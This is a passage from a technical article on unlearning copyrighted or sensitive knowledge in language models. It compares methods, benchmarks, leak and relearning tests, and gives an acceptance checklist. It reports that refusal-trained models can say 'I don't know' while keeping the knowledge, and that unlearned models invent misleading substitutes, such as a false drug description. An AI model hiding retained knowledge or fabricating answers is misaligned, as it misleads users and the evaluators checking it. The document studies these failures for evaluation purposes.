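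However, averaging over more substitute names made the model less like a retrained one. On TOFU's invented authors, a single substitute name matched the retrained model better than the average did, because a retrained model still makes confident guesses. A developer can therefore use fewer names to imitate retraining or more names to make the model express uncertainty.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 100 lesser-known people and deliberately left out celebrities, so the results may not carry over to Harry Potter.

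### Subtracting a helper model's logits

The reinforced model is useful because learning the books is easy and unlearning them is hard. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, relied on this even more heavily. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small helper to know the forget set and nothing else. When the combined system writes, it subtracts the helper's logits:

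z(unlearned) = z(original) − α · z(helper)

On a prompt about the forget set, the helper gives the topic token a high logit, so subtracting the helper's logits makes that token less likely. On other text, the researchers train the helper to give every token the same logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the model should keep its other knowledge, even where the retain set doesn't cover it.

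They tested this on Mistral 7B, after fine-tuning it on 400 passages from Harry Potter. ROUGE-L is out of 100 here.

| Model | ROUGE-L with the book | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the passages | 8.97 | 9.80 | 67.2% |
| After learning them | 16.98 | 9.81 | 66.9% |
| Plain reversal | 0 | 48.13 | 35.6% |
| GradDiff | 0 | 15.75 | 58.3% |
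| NPO with retain term | 5.76 | 14.85 | 61.8% |
| Helper subtraction | 4.58 | 9.95 | 66.9% |

General ability hardly changed, a much better result than reversal gave. But the test measures only copying, and the baseline methods ran for five passes at one learning rate, which may have been too long for plain reversal. The helper also needed reworded copies of the forget set. Without them, forget quality on TOFU fell from about 0.5 to about 0.0000001.

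Subtraction doesn't produce a sensible replacement either. When Ji and colleagues removed facts about Isaac Newton, the system eventually described Newton as a fictional character invented for the conversation.

Subtraction leaves the book in the original weights, and anyone who has those weights can run them without the helper. It therefore answers a legal complaint about the weights no better than output filtering does. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) offer a way to put the correction into the weights. They train two small helpers, typically one on the forget set and one on the retain set, and shift the main model's logits by the difference between the helpers' logits. They then train the main model to reproduce the corrected predictions without the helpers. This resembles the last step of Eldan and Russinovich's method, but it matches the full set of probabilities instead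 of a single target word.

On TOFU, training the helpers' effect into the main model clearly beat earlier methods that change the weights and kept most of the benefit of running the helpers. The approach was less effective at preventing word-for-word copying of news articles. Keeping the helpers running instead takes about 20% more computation if each is a tenth of the main model's size.

### Learning the books better, then moving the other way

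Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to the weights. They train the model to memorise the forget set better, with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set. They then start again from the original weights and move in the opposite direction:

θ(unlearned) = θ(original) + α(θ(original) − θ(memorised))

If memorising raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.1 and α is 4, the unlearned weight is 0.6. All the training uses ordinary descent, and the reversal is one subtraction at the end. These are their results on MUSE-News, out of 100:

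| Model | Copying | Questions to forget | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Extrapolation, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| Extrapolation, α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 |
| Extrapolation, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| Extrapolation, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

With α between 1 and 2, the model came fairly close to a retrained model on all three measures. Values of 4 and above removed more than retraining would have. A developer can try several values in seconds without training again, which is much easier than finding the right moment to stop a reversed run.

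The method may be closer to reversal than its description suggests. Huang and colleagues found that it moved the weights in roughly the same direction as NPO. The main difference is that α fixes how far the weights move, so a loss with no lower limit can't keep moving them. For a small change, reversing the training on "Ron" still raises the most likely alternative, which may be "Hermione". And if the model is already nearly certain of "Ron", further memorising changes little, so there is little to reverse. The reinforced model, used alone, failed on Harry's best friends for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues did not test the novels, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

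### Training a refusal

A refusal is the easiest replacement answer to specify, because the same sentence can answer every forbidden question. JensUn++, the method from Peleg and colleagues, takes its refusal from the model's own replies to questions about things that don't exist. For Llama, this gave "I am unable to verify this information", and they added "Unfortunately".

The forget loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed log 2, to measure how far the model's predictions are from the refusal. The retain loss uses the same measure to keep the model's predictions close to its original ones. Half the weight in each loss goes to the first token, because an error there usually makes the rest of the response wrong.

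Peleg and colleagues also train the model to refuse after it has begun a true answer. In their training examples, a varying number of the answer's first words come before the refusal. For a question about Harry's owl, the model might learn to continue "The owl is called" with "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Without such examples, a user who supplied the start of the answer might get the rest. They also rescale the forget loss's gradient on the logits to about the same length as the retain loss's gradient, so that the forget loss doesn't overwhelm the retain loss.

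After unlearning all four SUITE topics in turn, Llama 3.2 3B kept 3% of the facts and gave no gibberish answers to forget questions. Its average accuracy on retain questions fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%. These are strong results, but each topic was a set of 25 facts in question-and-answer form. A novel series has thousands of facts, and users may want the model to continue a story as well as answer questions. In the middle of a scene at school, "Sarah and Emily" would be a good continuation, unlike a refusal.

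### A plausible invention or an honest refusal

Replacement answers are fluent but can mislead people. When asked who Harry Potter was, Eldan and Russinovich's model described him as a British actor, writer and director. When asked for fictional schools, it named a "Hogwarts School for Magic" and attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough, a real novelist. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the model attributed the Quaffle, a ball used in Quidditch, to Terry Pratchett's Discworld books.

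*Unlearners Can Lie* classes such substitutes as dishonest and argues that they mislead users more than an admission of uncertainty would. The objection is stronger for medicine than for novels. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with a different unlearning method invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. Someone who believed that description could be hurt.

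Training on invented facts may also make a model less truthful about other subjects. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of removing knowledge of real public figures from Llama 3 8B. The last column shows scores on HaluEval, a hallucination test where higher is better.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | HaluEval |
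|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3% | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Plain reversal | 46.8% | 79.3% | 65.7% |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Refusal training | 51.7% | 74.1% | 85.1% |
| Training on invented passages | 62.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| AltPO, which rewards invented answers | 28.1% | 52.8% | 45.4% |

Plain reversal damaged retained knowledge the least here, so a replacement target does not guarantee a better result. Refusal training scored highest on HaluEval, but Ye and colleagues suspect that it did so because the model refused too often. On a second model, Mistral 7B, refusal training lowered the score from 81.9% to 76.4%, although both methods that used inventions lowered it further.

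Some of the trouble comes from invented passages that contradict each other. One may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo, and nearly half of the pairs of passages pushed the weights in conflicting directions. When Ye and colleagues made the passages consistent, forget accuracy improved, falling from 48.8% to 37.6%. But retain accuracy stayed at about 57%, so contradictions probably don't explain most of the damage to other knowledge.

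It is unclear how far these findings apply to Eldan and Russinovich's method. Ye and colleagues say it can produce contradictions, but they did not test it. Most of the method's training targets are ordinary words the model would have predicted anyway, and the model's benchmark scores fell only slightly, but those benchmarks don't measure how often it makes things up.

Training on invented answers can also remove more knowledge than retraining without the forget set would. *CiPO* (2026) makes reasoning models forget by using plausible wrong answers that change every relevant fact. But a model that never saw the forget set would sometimes answer correctly. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* found that a model retrained without a given Wikipedia article could still predict some facts that appeared only in that article, by inferring them from related material.

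Refusals can be dishonest, because a model can learn to output "I don't know" while retaining the knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports that a model trained to refuse did so on many open questions about hazardous biology but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material. Even after another method had first removed the knowledge, refusal training produced unstable answers. The model refused 63% of questions when first asked, but only 26% of all questions both initially and after a follow-up. The paper's own method, ReVa, instead trains the model's internal state on these questions to resemble its state when it refuses. That raised the share of questions refused both times to 45%, or to 63% with a different starting model.

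For direct questions about Harry Potter, a stable refusal seems better than an invented biography, as long as the knowledge is really gone and the model still answers questions about other books. For stories and other running text, generic predictions are more useful, and inventing a friend called Sarah does not mislead anyone. A developer could train for both, using refusals as the targets for the question set and generic predictions for the novels.

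## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only unspoken

A model that no longer answers questions about Harry Potter may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped producing it in response to those questions. Someone who can only chat with the model may never notice the difference, but it matters much more when the weights are public, as they are for Eldan and Russinovich's model, because anyone can then try unusual prompts or train the model further.

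### Why a good forgetting score can mislead

Most forgetting scores measure whether the model still gives one particular answer. A model can assign a low probability to the exact text and still state the same fact in other words, as in the example of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language.

The model may also have lost only the opening of its answer. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, trained models to forget the full names of some of TOFU's invented authors. Many of the original answers began with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed the phrase more than the name. When the team supplied the opening, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. The test had only about ten questions, but the effect is large. When the researchers reworded the forget questions in varied ways before unlearning, the rate fell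 to 30% after 25 unlearning steps and to zero later in the run.

A low overlap score also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a wrong answer can share few words with the right one but still contain names from the books. Gibberish doesn't show it either. A model that only repeats "always" can't state a fact even if it still stores it, and further training might restore its ability to write sentences.

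Even if a model's outputs perfectly match those of a model retrained without the topic, the knowledge might still be in its weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with one model trained on both wanted and unwanted material and another trained only on the wanted material. The researchers trained the first to copy the second's predictions, then trained both on the unwanted material. The first model learned it significantly faster. A randomly initialised model that had copied the same predictions did not show this speedup, so the difference probably came from what was left in the first model's weights.

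### Leaks from the public Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich found no trace of the books in most of their model's responses, but they reported the leaks mentioned earlier: "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools and the insult "Mudblood". The model did better on other prompts from the same set, calling the wizards' bus the "Magic Express" and the goblins' bank "the Academy of Magic".

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* later reported two more leaks from the released model. The first prompt described a fantasy sport with broomsticks, hoops and a small golden winged ball, without naming the series. The right answer was Quidditch, but the model gave the answer mentioned earlier, which linked the Quaffle to Discworld. The second prompt asked for the missing name, Peter Pettigrew, among the four creators of the Marauder's Map. The model gave a hint that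 this person was a student at Beauxbatons Academy, another school in the novels.

Both answers are wrong, so an automatic test that looked for "Quidditch" and "Peter Pettigrew" would count them as successful forgetting. But the prompts contained neither "Quaffle" nor "Beauxbatons", and a model is very unlikely to guess an invented word. The paper also credits the model with recovering the rules of Quidditch, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt had already supplied most of them. The two examples show that some links survived, but not how often a user would come across them.

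### Which leaks matter

Eldan and Russinovich argue that the leaks they found reveal only "wikipedia-level knowledge" and nothing that would require reading the books. They suspect the leaks come from writing about the series that their forget set didn't cover, such as material on merchandise and the theme park. The model may well have learned some of the leaked knowledge there. But "Hogwarts" and "Mudblood" both appear in the novels, and the forget set also had encyclopedia-style entries. The unlearning data therefore contained these words, and the model still produced them in some contexts.

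The Hogwarts leak is acceptable if the aim is to match retraining, but a failure if the aim is to remove the whole topic. Leaking a long passage from the novels, or a minor plot detail that nobody discusses elsewhere, would be a failure by either standard.

A model can predict a word correctly without remembering the topic. After a prompt ending "he felt the scar on his", the original model gave the first part of "forehead" a probability of almost 1. Unlearning reduced it to 0.19 and raised "hand" to 0.62. Someone who had never heard of Harry Potter might guess "forehead" about 19% of the time, so unlearning does not need to reduce its probability to zero.

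Some removed facts can also be worked out from facts that remain. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* searched for chains of related knowledge that support 200 target facts and accepted about 20 chains per fact on one model with 27 billion weights. A test of single statements could miss facts that can still be inferred this way, which is one reason to include the indirect questions described earlier.

### Training the unlearned model again

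Another way to look for leftover knowledge is to train the unlearned model briefly on text that doesn't contain the answers. If the answers come back, the new text can't have supplied them. Hu and colleagues built this test into BLUR. The scores below measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the original model's answers to Harry Potter questions reappears.

| Unlearning method | Before further training | After text about Harry Potter | After text about wizards and magic | After meaningless filler |
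|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reversal | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

After plain reversal, related text raised the overlap from 0.29 to 0.49, while filler left it unchanged. Part of the reason is probably that the knowledge was still in the weights and the related text made it accessible again, but these results don't prove it.

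The related text contains some answers, although Hu and colleagues intended to exclude them. Yoon and colleagues reprint the text, which includes Harry's date of birth and the fact that Dumbledore left Ron a device called the Deluminator. Both facts answer questions in a published sample of ten from the test. The text also uses the vocabulary of the series, which could raise a word-overlap score even when the answers are wrong.

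The score can also rise because the model's prose improves. SCRUB had badly damaged the model's prose, and training on filler alone raised the model's score from 0.18 to 0.30, although filler contains no facts. Hu and colleagues did not report scores on unrelated questions after the further training. If those scores rose as much, the change would have little to do with Harry Potter. They also had no comparison model that was not trained on text about the series before going through the same further training.

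The original test made a single pass over each text, so the model trained longer on longer texts. Yoon and colleagues reran it with equal amounts of training and took the best score reached at any point. Filler then restored about as much of the Harry Potter answers as related text did. Taking the best score can inflate results through chance fluctuations, but this applies to every text. The finding that overlap stays at 0.29 after filler therefore depends on how long the training lasts and when the researchers measure.

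Another test used ten Harry Potter trivia questions after plain reversal. Training on the related text had little effect, even though it contained the answers to five of them. Training on trivia about other fiction, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored good answers, and some scores matched or exceeded those from before unlearning. That trivia didn't contain the Harry Potter answers, so some knowledge had probably survived. But scores above the original suggest that the model also got better at answering trivia in general, and a model could give a plausible answer to a question such as "What is the ultimate message of the Harry Potter series?" without knowledge of the books.

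The clearest evidence comes from Yoon and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, which included a retrained model for comparison. They trained both the unlearned models and the retrained model on questions about other authors' full names. Afterward, the unlearned models produced the forgotten names again, but the retrained model never did. In this case, the names must still have been in the unlearned models' weights.

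The same experiment shows that passing one such test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. After 50 steps of plain reversal, training on other facts about the forgotten authors recovered none of their names, but training on name questions about different authors quickly recovered the forgotten names. A developer who had tried only the other facts would have wrongly concluded that the names were gone. Models that had learned to refuse were even more vulnerable and recovered almost fully within a few steps.

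Fast relearning isn't proof of leftover knowledge either. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld all training on how to respond to check from chess models that otherwise learned normally. When they later allowed that training, the models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, not counting a short warm-up. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one. The models had picked up much of the skill from the rest of chess, and they needed even less data to learn it as they improved. An unlearned model's relearning speed can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with that of a model that never had the material.

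### Looking inside the model

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for leftover knowledge without asking the model to answer. They take a question about a topic, write a version without the identifying names, and subtract the model's internal state for the nameless version from its state for the original. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the topic and scatter if it doesn't.

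The method separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested, but this was an easy comparison because every model knew the first topic and none knew the second. After unlearning, models with greater scatter tended to show less recovery when the researchers put examples in the prompt. The correlation was only about −0.5, however, and for other attacks greater scatter could go with more recovery. Scatter is therefore a useful warning sign but too uncertain to decide whether to accept or reject a model.

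### A model trained with removal in mind

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* makes the comparison that BLUR lacks. The researchers trained two models with about a billion weights each, one on web text and the seven Harry Potter novels, and the other on the web text alone. In the first model, only some of the neurons, the small computing units inside each layer, are active for every document. The rest form a shared pool, and each source of text uses its own fixed selection from that pool.

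The neurons selected for a source are trained on fewer other documents, so less of what they learn is overwritten. They learn the details specific to that source first, and training then does little to store those details in the neurons that serve every document. To remove the novels, the developer switches off the neurons selected for them and instead uses those selected for the most similar other source.

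With the novels' neurons switched off, the model matched the one that had never seen the books on every test reported:

- Its loss on the text of the novels was about the same. With the neurons on, the loss was lower.
- On 200 fill-in-the-blank questions, it favoured the right answers no more than the comparison model did. With the neurons on, it favoured them more, so it had learned facts as well as wording.
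- Prompts optimised to extract the text of the books worked no better than on the comparison model.
- When the researchers trained both models on part of the novels, their loss on the rest fell at about the same rate. Unlearning with NPO on an ordinary model came undone within ten steps.

The relearning result is the most convincing because the comparison model shows how much any model would gain from training on part of a Harry Potter book. But the experiment is small. The model's text is barely coherent even with the novels' neurons on, and a model this weak contains much less knowledge of the series than Llama 2 does, so much less could remain hidden.

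The design also preserved related knowledge in another experiment, which treated about six million Wikipedia articles as separate sources. Switching off one article removed facts found only in that article and kept facts that also appeared in others. Removing an article with plain reversal or NPO damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate.

### What planning ahead buys and costs

The main benefit is that removal needs no further training or retain set, so nobody has to judge when to stop training. Any loss of general ability appears small. On four standard benchmarks, the design averaged 0.560 and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 0.555. These benchmarks might miss much of the damage at this scale, though. On WinoGrande, for example, both models scored little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

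The developer has to define the sources before training, and how to handle a removal request that doesn't fit them is still an open problem. The Harry Potter experiment treated the novels as one source and sorted the web text by topic into 5,000 others. Fan discussions and film reviews in the web text would stay available after the novels were switched off. That is the right result if the goal is to match a model retrained without the novels, but a developer who wanted to remove the whole topic would have had to group that text with the novels in advance. The researchers also leave open how to train such a model further into a chatbot without mixing the sources again. A prompt that draws on several sources can activate only one of them.

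Switching neurons off also leaves their contents in the weights. Anyone with a copy could switch them back on, so this wouldn't resolve a legal complaint about the weights. The developer could permanently set those neurons to zero, but the reported tests covered only switching them off. Permanent deletion would also affect other sources that use the same pool. In the Wikipedia version, each article uses 100 of 8,000 pool neurons, so each neuron is used by about 75,000 articles on average. Deleting one article would remove only about 1.25 of another article's 100 neurons, but deleting 80 articles would remove about 63% of the pool. Permanent deletion therefore seems practical for a few large sources, such as a novel series, but not for frequent small requests.

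For models that already exist, none of this is available, and the developer has to rely on tests.

### A checklist for acceptance

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* proposes setting two rates in advance: how often the model must respond acceptably to questions about what it should keep, and how often it must fail on questions about what it should forget. These rates make a claim of forgetting easy to check. For example, a tester can support a leak rate below 1% with 95% confidence by asking 299 randomly chosen questions and finding no leaks. The result applies only to questions like those in the test, and a determined user will ask others. A model that produces gibberish would also meet the forgetting target, so the test needs a separate requirement for readable English.

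A buyer or reviewer should accept an unlearned model only if all of these hold:

1. The developer decided before training which questions belong on each side, and whether the aim is to match a retrained model or to remove the whole topic.
2. The model doesn't reveal the forgotten facts in any tested wording, including reverse and indirect questions, prompts that supply the start of the answer, and descriptions that leave out the names. If the aim is to match retraining, it may reveal them as often as a retrained model would.
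3. It doesn't recite the novels, and someone has read its wrong answers to check for telltale words such as "Quaffle".
4. Its replies about the topic are readable English, whether they are refusals or plausible alternatives.
5. Its scores on the keep-side questions are within an agreed margin of the original model's. With 400 questions and accuracy near 50%, chance alone can move a score by about five points either way.
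6. It can still use facts that the prompt supplies, and it still answers the harmless half of a mixed question.
7. If outsiders can get the weights or train the model further, its knowledge of the topic returns no faster than a model that never had it would learn it. Without such a model for comparison, the developer should claim only that the model withholds the knowledge under the tests performed.
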